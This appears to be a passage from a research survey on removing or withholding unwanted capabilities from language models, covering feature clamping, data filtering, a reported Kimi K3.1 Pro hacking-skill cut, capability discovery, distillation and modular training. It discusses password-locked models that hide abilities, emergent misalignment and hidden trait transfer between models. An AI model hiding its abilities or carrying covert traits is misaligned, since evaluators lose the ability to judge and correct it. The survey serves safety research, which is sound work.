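Gilligan-Lee and colleagues prove that the strongest pattern approximates the unwanted factor under three assumptions. The factor must push the weights the same way in every example, the task must be varied enough to spread its effect over many patterns, and the factor's effect must be much stronger than the task's. They chose datasets for which these assumptions were plausible. GRASP removes the strongest pattern whatever it represents, so if the assumptions fail, it may remove part of the skill the developer wanted. They suggest inspecting the patterns before deciding whether to remove them, which again requires a person or model to judge what is unwanted.

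### Clamping features chosen with a forget set

Researchers have also used sparse features for ordinary unlearning, where nobody has to recognise the target because a forget set supplies it. Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024), in *Applying Sparse Autoencoders to Unlearn Knowledge in Language Models*, looked for features that were often active on text related to bioweapons but rarely on Wikipedia text. Whenever one of these features became active, they clamped it to a fixed negative value:

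f<sub>i</sub>′ = −c if f<sub>i</sub> > 0, and f<sub>i</sub>′ = 0 otherwise

Setting the features to zero, as SHIFT does, had no useful effect. One feature responded to text about natural selection and adaptation. When it was set to zero, the model still assigned a probability above 0.99 to the right answer to a question about antibiotic resistance in bats. The model settled on a wrong answer only when the researchers lowered the feature to about −20. It evidently had other ways to reach the right answer. The negative value worked by pushing the activations in the opposite direction, which is closer to steering than to deletion.

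Clamping 10 to 20 features made a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model fail many of the hazardous biology questions it had answered correctly. It damaged the model's answers on unrelated subjects more than the unlearning method RMU did, but raised the loss on ordinary web text less. In a second Gemma model, pushing along random directions worked as well as pushing along the chosen features' directions. Clamping may therefore sometimes just disrupt the model whenever it detects biology.

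*Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (Khoriaty, Shportko and colleagues, 2025) describes two attempts to limit the damage by intervening less often. Clamp Prime ignores activations barely above zero. Refusal Clamp acts only when a hazardous-biology feature passes a threshold, and then clamps a single feature labelled as refusal. The table shows accuracy on multiple-choice questions, where guessing would give 25 per cent.

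| Method | Hazardous biology | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.6% | 57.1% |
| RMU | 31.5% | 58.3% |
| Clamp Prime | 29.9% | 55.2% |
| Refusal Clamp | 27.2% | 53.5% |

Khoriaty and colleagues combine the two columns into one score, on which Refusal Clamp narrowly beats RMU (0.82 to 0.81). But the model lost no general knowledge under RMU. The comparison also slightly favours clamping, because the team chose the features by contrasting hazardous biology with harmless biology, whereas RMU had only Wikipedia text as its retain set. Like steering, clamping leaves the weights unchanged, so it only suppresses the knowledge.

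### How dictionary size affects unlearning

A small dictionary may merge the target and unrelated concepts into one feature, so that suppressing it harms both. In *Understanding Sparse Autoencoder Dictionary Size for Unlearning and Mechanistic Interpretability in LLMs*, Hatua, Cano and Subudhi (2026) tested whether larger dictionaries avoid this. They taught four models facts about fictional authors, then suppressed the 50 to 500 features most specific to one author. They measured selectivity, essentially the rise in loss on the forget set divided by the rise on the retain set. A value of 1 means the loss rises equally on both.

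| Dictionary size | GPT-2 Small (117M) | GPT-2 Medium (345M) | GPT-2 Large (774M) | Llama 3.2 (1B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 2.34 | 2.55 | 1.08 | 3.08 |
| 16,000 | 2.17 | 2.62 | 4.32 | 4.35 |
| 64,000 | 2.03 | 3.48 | 5.52 | 6.06 |

Larger dictionaries helped the two larger models most and slightly hurt the smallest, probably because a larger dictionary separates the two sets of facts better when the model itself represents them separately. In GPT-2 Large, the features most specific to an author overlapped less between the forget set and the retain set as the dictionary grew, with the overlap in active features falling from 0.90 to 0.47. In GPT-2 Small, it rose from 0.89 to nearly 1. Llama fits this explanation less well, since its overlap and selectivity both rose as the dictionary grew from 4,000 to 16,000 features.

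Selectivity is a ratio, so a high value does not mean that the model forgot much. The best layer varied between models without a clear pattern, so developers would have to find it by testing layers with a forget set. Another disadvantage of larger dictionaries is that a person has more features to read through. The largest dictionaries here contain 16 times as many features as the smallest.

### Finding and recognising the right features

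A person using SHIFT had to read only 67 features because the method covered only those that affected one classifier. Reading all 2.1 million features in the GPT-4o dictionary described earlier, at one minute each, would take 35,000 hours.

Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, narrowed the search without reading labels such as "first person narrative". Even their smallest dictionaries had more than 60,000 features. They compared an ordinary model with a misaligned copy, took the features that had changed most and steered both models with each one. They looked for features that caused misbehaviour in the ordinary model and reduced it in the misaligned copy, and selected 20. But this method requires a model that already misbehaves, prompts that bring out the misbehaviour and a grader that can detect it.

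They then fine-tuned the ordinary model with a penalty for moving any of the 20 features in the harmful direction. When the model was trained on bad financial advice, a strong penalty reduced misaligned answers from 40 to 2.8 per cent, but 12 per cent of answers became incoherent. Freezing the later layers largely avoided this side effect. Penalising the same 20 features also worked when the model was trained on bad advice about other subjects.

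With longer training, however, the misalignment came back. Ustaomeroglu and Qu searched again and found other features in the same layer that could now produce it. Penalising these as well kept misalignment lower. A judge who correctly marks every harmful feature at one stage of training may therefore still miss the ones that produce misalignment later.

A large dictionary can also split one behaviour into several narrow features, none of which looks important alone. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, therefore group features that tend to be active together. They apply this method to preference data, the pairs of better and worse answers that developers use to shape a model's behaviour, so that a user can reject an unwanted behaviour before the model learns it. From the groups in one widely used dataset, they predicted that training would weaken an 8-billion-parameter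 model's refusals of unsafe requests, and it did. Predictions were less accurate for behaviours tied to particular kinds of prompt, which often made up only about 0.1 per cent of the data.

Some features combine wanted and unwanted concepts. *Rethinking Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) found that features in an image model represented "human + male" or "human + female" instead of gender alone, so projecting them out also removed information about hair. A judge who saw such a feature as "human" would keep the gender information in it, while one who saw it as "male" would delete more than gender information.

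A language model can inspect far more features than a person can, but at the fourth level of knowledge it would also lack the concept needed to mark a harmful feature for deletion.

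## Emergent capabilities and the Kimi K3.1 Pro case

Developers can examine a model's features to look for capabilities it already has. They can also try to stop a capability from forming by leaving material about it out of the training data, but they have to foresee the capability first. This is difficult if large models have it and smaller ones show no sign of it.

### Emergence and the choice of metric

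Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extending the smaller models' results. In one test of short sums, GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters, where accuracy rose sharply. (Emergent misalignment, described earlier, is a different phenomenon.)

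Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argue that many of these jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. Suppose an answer has L tokens and the model gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others. If only a perfect answer counts, the expected score is

A = p<sup>L</sup>

Suppose a model gets each token right with probability p, and a ten-token answer counts only if every token is right. Raising p from 0.5 to 0.8 lifts the score from 0.001 to 0.11, but raising it from 0.8 to 0.99 lifts the score to 0.90, so steady improvement can look like a sudden jump. When Schaeffer and colleagues counted wrong tokens instead of perfect answers, GPT-3's progress in arithmetic looked smooth. On BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, more than 92 per cent of the reported emergent abilities appeared under two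 metrics.

A smoother metric can make a jump in capability predictable, but someone has to choose the task before choosing the metric. The jump can also matter in practice, because a program written to exploit a software flaw may not work at all if it is only 90 per cent correct.

Later work has not made prediction reliable. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reviewed existing data and found that performance on specific tasks followed a simple, predictable trend in only 39 per cent of cases. Seemingly harmless changes to an experiment could change the trend completely. For *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), Zhao, Qin and colleagues trained models that differed only in their random starting values. Some learned a skill while others did not. Larger models were more likely to succeed, so testing one model per size could show a sudden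 jump even though the chance of success had risen gradually. These studies all concern tasks that the researchers had already named.

### Removing cyberattack data from Kimi K3.1 Pro

A capability can also grow as a side effect of more training, without making the model larger. The *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, describes K3.1 Pro as a version of the earlier Kimi K3 with much more post-training, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards. The tasks came from hundreds of domains. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that Moonshot noticed the model getting steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws as post-training increased. The company traced the improvement to security material in the general training data and to security tasks in post-training.

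Moonshot planned to publish the weights, after which it could not recall the model or control its use. *Модель Kimi K3.1 Pro научилась ломать Linux без спроса* (Antipov, 2026) reports that the company removed security material from both sources but kept ordinary programming and debugging tasks. Moonshot also trained an unfiltered version with the same recipe, so comparing the two models directly measures the effect of filtering.

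The test used real flaws in software such as the Linux kernel and the Exim mail server. The model received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint. It had to write an exploit that let it run code of its choice in an isolated environment and retrieve a hidden string. It had up to three attempts at each task, with no strict limit on time or the amount of text it generated. The table gives Moonshot's results as reported by Constantin (2026) in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.

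| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the removals | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |

Filtering removed 9.5 of the 57.2 percentage points that the unfiltered version had gained over K3, or about a sixth. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, a single attempt would succeed about 13 per cent of the time for K3, 54 per cent for the unfiltered version and 43 per cent for the released one. By that measure, filtering would have removed more than a quarter of the gain. The conversion is rough because some flaws are harder to exploit than others.

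Moonshot tried to reduce K3.1 Pro's hacking ability without removing it completely. Baptista (2026), in *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, reports that the company wanted to avoid releasing open weights that would advance the frontier of cyber capability, but still wanted organisations to be able to use the model to check their own software. The cut moved K3.1 Pro from above DeepSeek's open model to below it, which fits the company's aim. But it did little to withhold the capability, since the released model still solved more than twice as many tasks as K3.

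### Leftover data or general programming skill

One possible explanation is that the filter missed some relevant material. Security knowledge is scattered through ordinary programming text, and a bug report or a note about a memory error can explain a flaw without looking like hacking material. K3.1 Pro also started from K3, so it presumably kept whatever K3 had learned about attacks. K3 had solved only a third of the tasks with that knowledge, but further training may have made K3.1 Pro better at using it.

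Antipov reports Moonshot's assessment that progress in programming, finding errors and carrying out long sequences of actions improves hacking even when a developer stops training for it. The formula for A shows how this could happen. Suppose an exploit takes 20 steps, such as reading a function, working out where data sit in memory and correcting a failed attempt. Raising the reliability of each step from 90 to 98 per cent raises the chance of completing all 20 from 12 to 67 per cent, and none of the steps has to be specific to hacking. Barez and colleagues had anticipated this problem, arguing that a model could reconstruct exploits from basic programming concepts.

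General skill probably accounts for much of the remaining gain. The released model improved on K3 by 47.7 points even though Moonshot had tried to remove all the security tasks from its practice. The test also supplies the code and a hint, which makes general skill more important and recall of particular flaws less so. But the same scores could result if the filter missed many security tasks.

Developers could test the explanations by training several versions with increasingly strict filters. If the hacking score levelled off well above K3's while the filters kept catching more security material, general skill would be the more likely cause. If the score kept falling, they would also have to test the versions on ordinary programming. Finding a vulnerability is a form of debugging, so a strict enough filter would start to remove skills that Moonshot wanted to keep.

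The removal may also be easy to reverse. The weights are now public on Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* page, so anyone with enough computing power can train the model on hacking material. Antipov noted before the release that nobody knew how hard it would be to restore what Moonshot had removed.

### Filtering biology from the start

Topic-based filtering has worked much better for hazardous biology. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens, some with documents about the topic and some without.

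The filter used key terms that a language model extracted from the 24,453 documents in the biology forget set that accompanies the WMDP benchmark. It flagged any document containing at least two of these terms. The strong version removed all flagged documents, which made up 8.4 per cent of the documents in the main stage of training. A weaker version sent flagged documents from the final stage to a classifier, which returned about half of them to the training data. Running the classifier added less than 1 per cent to the training computation.

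Always choosing the longest answer scores 46 per cent on the WMDP biology questions, compared with 25 per cent for random guessing. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also used a version that scores each answer separately, so the model cannot compare the options. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version and showed no noticeable loss on tests of general ability.

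The filtered models also resisted retraining. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned them on the hazardous biology documents for 10,000 steps, or about 305 million tokens, and found them more than ten times as resistant as models protected by the best methods applied after training. One of those methods, circuit breaking, pushes the activations for forget-set text away from their original direction. Fine-tuning on harmless encyclopedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking but did not raise the filtered models' scores, because they had never learned most of the knowledge that circuit breaking only hides.

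Teaching the filtered models false information as well did not help. When O'Brien and colleagues added altered versions of the biology documents to the final stage of training, the models' scores often rose. The researchers suspect the altered text made the models familiar enough with biological language to exploit shortcuts in the questions.

All of this depended on a good description of the target. Experts had assembled the forget set that the list of terms came from, and had labelled some of the examples used to train the classifier. A developer who discovered another dangerous topic after training would have to filter the data again and retrain the model from scratch.

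### Why facts may be easier to withhold than skills

The biology and hacking cases differ in too many ways to compare directly. K3.1 Pro has about 400 times as many parameters as the model in the biology case, and Moonshot filtered the data it used to further train an existing model. The biology test requires factual answers, whereas the hacking test requires a working program.

Even so, there is a plausible reason for the difference. Only a few documents may report which mutations researchers saw in a particular virus experiment, and a model trained without them cannot work out the answer from general biology. But a model can assemble an exploit from steps it has practised on harmless tasks, run it, and use the result to correct mistakes, so it can make up for some missing knowledge by trial and error.

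O'Brien and colleagues draw a related distinction between knowledge and propensities, such as a tendency to write toxic text. They suggest that filtering works for precise knowledge that comes from a small part of the training data, but not for propensities, because these don't depend on precise knowledge. They tested models that other researchers had trained on data filtered for harmful content, and these models did not consistently resist fine-tuning attacks better than models trained on unfiltered data. Hacking falls between the two categories because it requires some precise facts and much general skill.

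A developer can still withhold some skills. The small models that Lee and colleagues trained without multiplication and division were slow to learn them later. Those skills were narrow, and the models had little other training to build them from. Success may depend mostly on how much of the withheld skill a model can construct from the remaining data, and a more capable model can probably construct more.

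### Working out what the data leave out

Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) showed in *Connecting the Dots* that a language model can infer a fact that appears in no training document. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on the distances between known cities and an unnamed place, identified by a code such as "City 50337". Afterwards the models could say that the place was Paris and answer other questions about it. They did so without seeing the distances in the prompt or writing out any reasoning, so they must have combined the distances during training.

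The researchers tried five kinds of task. In one, the models saw only inputs and outputs of an unknown mathematical function and could then write a definition of it. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5, but the results were unreliable overall, especially for smaller models and more complicated patterns.

This is a problem for any filter that judges documents one at a time. A single distance reveals almost nothing about the hidden city, so the filter would not remove it. To prevent the inference, the developer would have to know which harmless documents together reveal the answer. Nobody has shown that a model can reconstruct hazardous biology this way, and the 6.9-billion-parameter models in *Deep Ignorance* may have been too weak to do so. The filter's success on those models therefore does not guarantee that it would work as well on a much larger one.

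### Putting the knowledge back through the prompt

Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024) describe a simpler route in *UnUnlearning*. If a user explains the missing knowledge in the prompt, a model that reasons well can act as though it had never forgotten it. Their argument is conceptual and applies even to exact unlearning. They conclude that developers also need to filter a model's inputs and outputs.

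O'Brien and colleagues tested filtered models on 1,000 multiple-choice questions written from the abstracts of biology papers. In the closed-book version the model received only the question, and in the open-book version it also received the abstract, which contained the answer. The filtered models did well on the open-book version. Adding circuit breaking made them much worse at using the abstract, but no combination of defences withstood an attack that used both fine-tuning and the abstract.

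The open-book result may be less worrying than it looks, since anyone who can find the right abstract can read it without a model's help. O'Brien and colleagues also suggest that a company that runs a model on its own servers could benefit by keeping dangerous knowledge out of the weights and letting only trusted users connect the model to a database that contains it. The risk is greater when the model contributes skill as well as facts. In Moonshot's test, the source code and the hint supply much of the specific information, and the model does the difficult work of turning it into an exploit.

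### Finding capabilities before naming them

Developers could act on more capabilities if they could discover them without a list of what to look for. In *Automated Capability Discovery*, Lu, Hu and Clune (2025) use one language model to explore another. The exploring model, called the scientist, looks at earlier tasks and invents a new one, with instructions and a way to score the answers. The other model, called the subject, attempts it. The system keeps tasks that differ in an interesting way from those it already has, and these influence what the scientist proposes next.

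In tests on GPT, Claude and Llama models, the method produced thousands of tasks and grouped them into dozens of areas of ability or weakness. Human judges largely agreed with the automatic scores. A developer can read the list, find a capability they had not thought of, then describe it and try to remove it. But the scientist model can propose only tasks it can come up with, and the system must be able to recognise a good answer.

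The search can also fail because the model does badly at a task it is able to do. Fine-tuning the password-locked models described earlier on a few good demonstrations often brings out the hidden ability. Greenblatt and colleagues found that reinforcement learning often worked too when they had no demonstrations but could score the model's answers. Reinforcement learning is less likely to help if the locked model never succeeds by chance, because then there is no success to reward.

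Prompting can miss abilities that fine-tuning would reveal. *The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter, van der Weij and colleagues, 2025) used circuit breaking to make models' hidden abilities harder to elicit. Better prompts still brought out the hidden ability on multiple-choice questions, but only fine-tuning did so on a programming task.

### What a failed search shows

If a behaviour occurs at rate r, the chance that a tester never sees it in n randomly sampled prompts is (1 − r)<sup>n</sup>, which falls below 5 per cent once r exceeds about 3/n. After 3,000 answers without the behaviour, the tester can be fairly confident that its rate is below one in 1,000. A model that handles 10 million similar requests a day could still show the behaviour up to 10,000 times a day.

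*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) offers a partial remedy. The researchers estimate how likely each test prompt is to produce an unwanted output, even if the output never appears, and use the highest of these probabilities to predict the worst case among many more prompts. Their forecasts worked for up to 1,000 times as many prompts as they tested. However, the tester has to specify the unwanted output, and the forecast covers only prompts of the same kind. It would not cover a user who fine-tunes the model or supplies the missing knowledge.

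How much a failed search should reassure a developer depends on how often the same search succeeds when there is something to find. Let q be the probability, before the search, that the model has the capability, and let d be the chance that the search would detect it. If the search raises no false alarms, the probability after it finds nothing is

q(1 − d) / (1 − qd)

If q is 20 per cent, a search that detects 90 per cent of such capabilities but finds none would lower the probability to about 2 per cent. The *AuditBench* agent found planted behaviours 35.5 per cent of the time through ordinary conversation, and an unsuccessful search with that detection rate would lower the probability only to 14 per cent. Researchers can estimate the detection rate, d, for behaviours they know how to plant, but they cannot plant a capability that nobody can describe, so they have no direct way to measure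 how often a search would miss one.

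## Keeping only the skills that are wanted

A developer who cannot list a model's dangerous capabilities may still be able to list the useful ones. They could then keep those and remove everything else, including capabilities nobody has thought of.

### Describing what to keep

In *Deep Forgetting & Unlearning for Safely-Scoped LLMs*, Casper (2023) uses the term passive scoping for making a model incapable of anything except its intended task. He compares this to a whitelist. Active scoping is like a blacklist, in that the developer names a domain and makes the model incapable in it. Casper argues that passive scoping could prevent failures that developers cannot trigger or even anticipate before release, such as backdoors and unforeseen kinds of misuse.

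Training a model further on the wanted task does not remove its other skills. Casper's post reviews evidence that large pretrained models resist forgetting, and that fine-tuning mostly changes surface behaviour while leaving the underlying mechanisms in place. The post therefore recommends methods that control the training data or change the network's internals, including pruning and distillation.

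Casper gives two reasons why strict control of the data might not be enough. A model can probably learn harmful things from text that seems harmless, and a model trained on very little may be too weak to be useful. Barez and colleagues also raised the first problem, and a commenter illustrated it with a model that learns to carry out cyberattacks from computer science textbooks. A whitelist does not solve this problem, because a developer who wants a programming assistant would put those textbooks on the list.

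### A penalty on every part the task does not need

Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, tested ways of cutting a broad network down to a narrow one. One method continues training on the wanted task alone and adds a penalty on the weights:

min<sub>θ</sub> E<sub>x∈N</sub>[ℓ(x; θ)] + λ Σ<sub>g</sub> √(Σ<sub>i∈g</sub> θ<sub>i</sub><sup>2</sup>)

Here N is a set of examples of the wanted task, and each group g contains all the weights that lead into or out of one neuron. The square root is the length of the vector of weights in g. Its gradient always has length 1, so the penalty pulls the weights towards zero equally strongly however small they are. A neuron survives only if shrinking its weights further would raise the loss on the wanted task by more than it would reduce the penalty. A penalty on the squared weights would weaken as they shrank and leave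 many small ones behind.

Unlike the unlearning loss described earlier, this formula has no forget term. Nobody has to know what the vanishing neurons did.

The researchers then prune the network, which means deleting neurons. They score each one by how much its absence would change the average loss on the wanted task:

s<sub>g</sub> = |E<sub>x∈N</sub>[ℓ(x; θ) − ℓ(x; θ without g)]|

The method deletes neurons, starting with the lowest-scoring, until the network reaches the desired size. The network can then be trained briefly on the wanted task to repair the damage. For large networks, the method estimates all the scores from a single gradient.

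### Removing a skill in a synthetic task

Michaud and colleagues built a task from strings of zeros and ones to see what happens to unwanted skills. In one version, each string has six control bits and 18 task bits, with three task bits linked to each control bit. When one control bit is on, the network must determine whether the three linked task bits contain an odd number of ones. When three control bits are on, it must do the same for all nine linked task bits together. The networks learned six simple skills and two combined ones, and the researchers tried to keep one combined skill and remove the other.

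Pruning alone was unreliable. The researchers deleted as many neurons as they could while preserving the wanted skill, then retrained the network briefly. The retraining often brought back part of the unwanted skill, even though it was too short to teach that skill from scratch. How well pruning separated the two skills depended on the network's random starting values.

Pruning worked much better after 10,000 steps of training with the penalty. The researchers could delete more neurons without losing the wanted skill, and they could not recover the unwanted skill at any level of pruning. The method used only examples of the skill to keep, but the researchers had to know which skill to test for to check that it had been removed.

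### Narrow skills that depend on broader ones

A network trained only on the wanted task from the start may fail to learn it, so developers can't always avoid removal this way. In a second version of the synthetic task, four simple skills each covered four bits, and one combined skill covered all 16. Of 40 networks trained only on the combined skill, none learned it within two billion examples. When the data also included the simple skills, 27 of 40 learned it, usually within 200 million examples.

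The likely reason is that the networks first learned the four simple answers and then combined them in a later layer. Without the simple tasks, they had to discover the role of all 16 bits at once. Michaud and colleagues stress that the task is contrived and that narrow training sometimes works well, as with self-driving cars, which do not need to learn from a broad range of text. But where the effect occurs, the developer has to build a broad model first and then narrow it.

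Narrowing a model is difficult because networks do not keep each skill in its own set of neurons. Researchers pruned Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model, to keep its ability to predict Python code. Pruning quickly raised the loss, but a little more training on Python repaired the damage. After that training, the model performed almost equally well whether they had deleted the neurons scored as least important for Python or chosen neurons at random, so they had evidently not used the scores to isolate a separate set of Python neurons.

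Pruning still produced small Python models from less data than distillation or training from scratch. It also did better on images, where the researchers cut down a handwritten-digit classifier to handle only even digits. Only pruning could reliably produce networks with fewer than 25 hidden neurons at 97 per cent accuracy.

These two experiments measure how efficiently a developer can keep a skill. Michaud and colleagues did not test the pruned models outside the wanted domain, so the experiments don't measure what the models lost. Pruning without the penalty was more efficient on Llama, but in the synthetic task that method often left the unwanted skill recoverable.

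### Copying behaviour into a fresh network

Distillation trains a new model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of an existing one, the teacher. In the Korean experiment described earlier, the teacher had never seen Korean. Lee and colleagues then took teachers that had learned the unwanted skill, suppressed it with one of three ordinary unlearning methods, and distilled them into students. The students relearned the skill more slowly than their teachers, and in some cases almost as slowly as a model trained on filtered data.

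The student learns only from the teacher's outputs, which a suppressed skill hardly affects. Any skill that still shows in those outputs can pass to the student. In the arithmetic test, the teacher unlearned with RMU still solved 6.8 per cent of the multiplication and division problems, and its score on addition and subtraction had dropped to 62 per cent. A teacher unlearned with another method scored 1.3 per cent on multiplication and division and 80 per cent on addition and subtraction. The RMU teacher's student was less resistant to relearning than the other teacher's student.

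Training a student from random weights is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried starting from a damaged copy of the teacher:

θ<sub>student</sub> = (1 − α)θ<sub>teacher</sub> + αβN

N is random noise, β sets its scale and α sets the amount of damage. A higher α makes the removal harder to reverse, but the damage then takes more training to repair. At its strongest setting, this method (UNDO) matched the robustness of perfect data filtering with 60 to 80 per cent of the computation, and it needed labels for only 0.01 per cent of the pretraining data. On a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, it slowed the relearning of hazardous knowledge but lowered the score on a general knowledge test by almost 5 per cent. Other methods had a similar trade-off on that model. Lee and colleagues suspect they trained the student on too little text.

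UNDO begins with unlearning, so it still needs a forget set. A developer without one could distil the original model into a student using only text that shows wanted skills, and hope that the student doesn't learn the others.

### Traits that pass through unrelated text

That hope depends on the teacher's outputs carrying nothing besides the wanted skills. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment from 2025 in which a teacher model instructed to love cats continued lists of random numbers. The experimenters discarded any answer that contained something other than numbers. A student trained on the remaining lists, which had no visible reference to cats, sometimes named the cat as its favourite animal.

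Nief and colleagues found the effect fragile. It occurred when they trained LoRA adapters, small matrices added to a model's fixed weights, but disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the prompt. In one test, the student named the wolf 50 per cent of the time when the opening instructions matched those used in training, and 13 per cent without them. The rate before training was 9 per cent.

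According to *Imprinting* (Tang and Yen, 2026), most of the controlled experiments had used a student and teacher that started from the same model or closely matched ones. This suggested that a student with a different origin might be safe. Tang and Yen tested this with two versions of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, one trained to accept a risk of harm to people to meet a business goal and the other trained to avoid that risk. Both versions answered the same science and reasoning questions. Tang and Yen kept only the correct answers and used them to train students with other base models.

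A Qwen2.5 student avoided harm in 59 per cent of test scenarios after learning from the cautious teacher, and in 31 per cent after learning from the other teacher. For a Granite student from IBM, the figures were 52 and 28 per cent. Transfer from a Mistral teacher was weaker. Tests of whether the students refused harmful requests showed no consistent difference, so a developer who checked only refusals would have missed the change.

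Part of the signal was in the roughly 2 per cent of tokens where the two teachers would have written different words. Leaving these tokens out of training reduced the gap between the students from 28 to 20 percentage points for Qwen2.5 and from 23 to 10 for Granite. Having another model rewrite the answers did not remove the effect. *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable* (2026) reports that even when the first token on which the teachers would differ was masked in each example, the measured trait grew more than sixfold as the number of examples rose from 10,000 to 60,000.

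To find these tokens, a developer needs a second teacher that lacks the trait or has the opposite one. If nobody has noticed the trait, such a teacher may not exist.

### Training a part that can be removed

Another approach is to control where a network stores a skill as it trains. In *Gradient Routing*, Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) reserve part of a network for an unwanted skill and block some gradients, so that labelled examples of the skill mainly or only change that part. They delete that part after training.

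This requires labelled examples, as data filtering does, but it may work with fewer. The reserved part remains active when the model reads unlabelled text. If that part already helps predict a related passage, the error on the passage is small, so training does little to teach the rest of the network the same thing. Cloud and colleagues call this absorption. When they routed only the word "California" to one position in a model's activations, words such as "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento" also became associated with that position.

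One experiment tested removal on a small model trained on children's stories, where the unwanted data was the fifth of the stories that were about forests. Filtering was the most robust method when all the forest stories were labelled. With only some of them labelled, routing removed more than filtering did, even after retraining on 64 forest stories, but it made the model perform worse on the other stories.

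One experiment, on a model with 0.7 billion parameters, routed learning from just 20 words related to virology, such as "virus" and "vaccine", to a reserved part of the model. Deleting that part at first damaged the model's predictions on ordinary text as much as on virology. After brief repair and retraining on two virology texts, the loss was still 0.18 above its original level on virology and 0.03 above it on ordinary text. Leaving the 20 words out of the measurement hardly changed the virology figure, so the removal had spread beyond the labelled words. But someone first had to recognise those words as belonging to virology.

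### Missing and wrong labels

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a stricter version at Anthropic's fellowship programme, called selective gradient masking. It sorts the training data into three groups:

- Examples labelled as unwanted change only the reserved weights.
- Examples labelled as wanted pass through the network with the reserved weights set to zero, so the rest must manage without them.
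- Unlabelled examples train the whole network in the normal way.

The researchers trained a 64-million-parameter model on stories in English and Spanish, then removed Spanish. In one run, they left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. To measure how much of it reached the rest of the network, they asked how much Spanish an ordinary model would need to read to do equally well:

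leakage = 965,000 / 144,000,000 ≈ 0.7%

Filtering has 100 per cent leakage by definition, because the model learns normally from every document the filter misses. Leakage under masking stayed between 0.5 and 2 per cent when up to 40 per cent of the Spanish text was unlabelled, and it fell as the models grew from 8 to 64 million parameters.

A second test used Wikipedia articles that an automatic classifier had sorted by topic. Shilov and colleagues removed biology from a 254-million-parameter model and measured how much biology text the model then needed to match the loss of an unfiltered model. The strict filter also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment.

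| Method | Biology tokens needed to recover |
|---|---|
| RMU, applied after training | 13 million |
| Filtering out biology | 85 million |
| Strict filtering | 92 million |
| Selective gradient masking | 92 million |

Masking matched the strict filter while keeping more knowledge of the neighbouring subjects. It needed about 5 or 6 per cent more computation to reach the same general performance. The models were too small to test meaningfully for dangerous abilities, so the only evidence is loss measurements.

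### Removable modules in larger models

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, tested a related method on models with up to 5 billion parameters. They added a small module for each sensitive subject, such as virology or cybersecurity, that can be switched on or off after training, so one training run yields several versions of the model for different users. At every size, the effect of switching off a module closely matched that of filtering out its data, and larger models lost more of the removed capability. The retraining test was mild, using about half a million tokens.

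A model keeps some of its ability in a subject after the module for that subject is removed. In a test on children's stories, Roland and colleagues switched off the module for stories about deadlines. The model still predicted those stories as well as an ordinary model does after 61 per cent of its training. The figure was 65 per cent when the stories were filtered out of the training data instead. Most of the skills needed to write about deadlines are also needed to write about other subjects.

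All these methods require training from the start. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, 2026) introduces REX, a method that instead modifies a finished mixture-of-experts model. In such a model, a router sends each token to a few of many small subnetworks called experts. REX copies the experts that hazardous text activates more than ordinary text does. It then trains only the copies on hazardous text, and trains the original experts on ordinary text with the copies switched off. Finally, it deletes the copies and applies a light round of RMU to the remaining model.

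The table shows accuracy on hazardous biology questions before and after 250 million tokens of ordinary fine-tuning, which included no life-science data. Random guessing would score 25 per cent.

| Model | RMU, before | RMU, after | REX, before | REX, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 44.1% | 78.3% | 32.4% | 42.8% |
| Intern-S2 | 37.4% | 82.0% | 29.6% | 55.0% |
| Gemma 4 | 29.2% | 60.8% | 33.6% | 41.3% |

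This comparison gives REX an advantage because Jin and colleagues put the removable experts back for the fine-tuning and deleted them again afterwards, so those experts could absorb what the model relearned. Someone who downloads the public version would fine-tune it without them. The result applies to a developer's own later training, not to an attack on released weights.

Much hazardous knowledge also stayed in the shared parts of the network. On Intern-S2, deleting the experts lowered the biology score only from 79 to 64 per cent, and the RMU step accounted for most of the remaining fall. Fine-tuning easily reverses the effects of RMU, as the table shows.

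### Wanted skills for a general assistant

Routing and masking do not require a complete description of the capability to be removed, but the developer still has to name the subject and label some examples. Only the whitelist requires no description of that capability, and its clearest success is on a synthetic task with a handful of skills. The skills wanted from a general assistant do not fit on such a short list, because people use it for requests that its developers did not foresee. A set of examples that covered all those requests would look much like the original training data.

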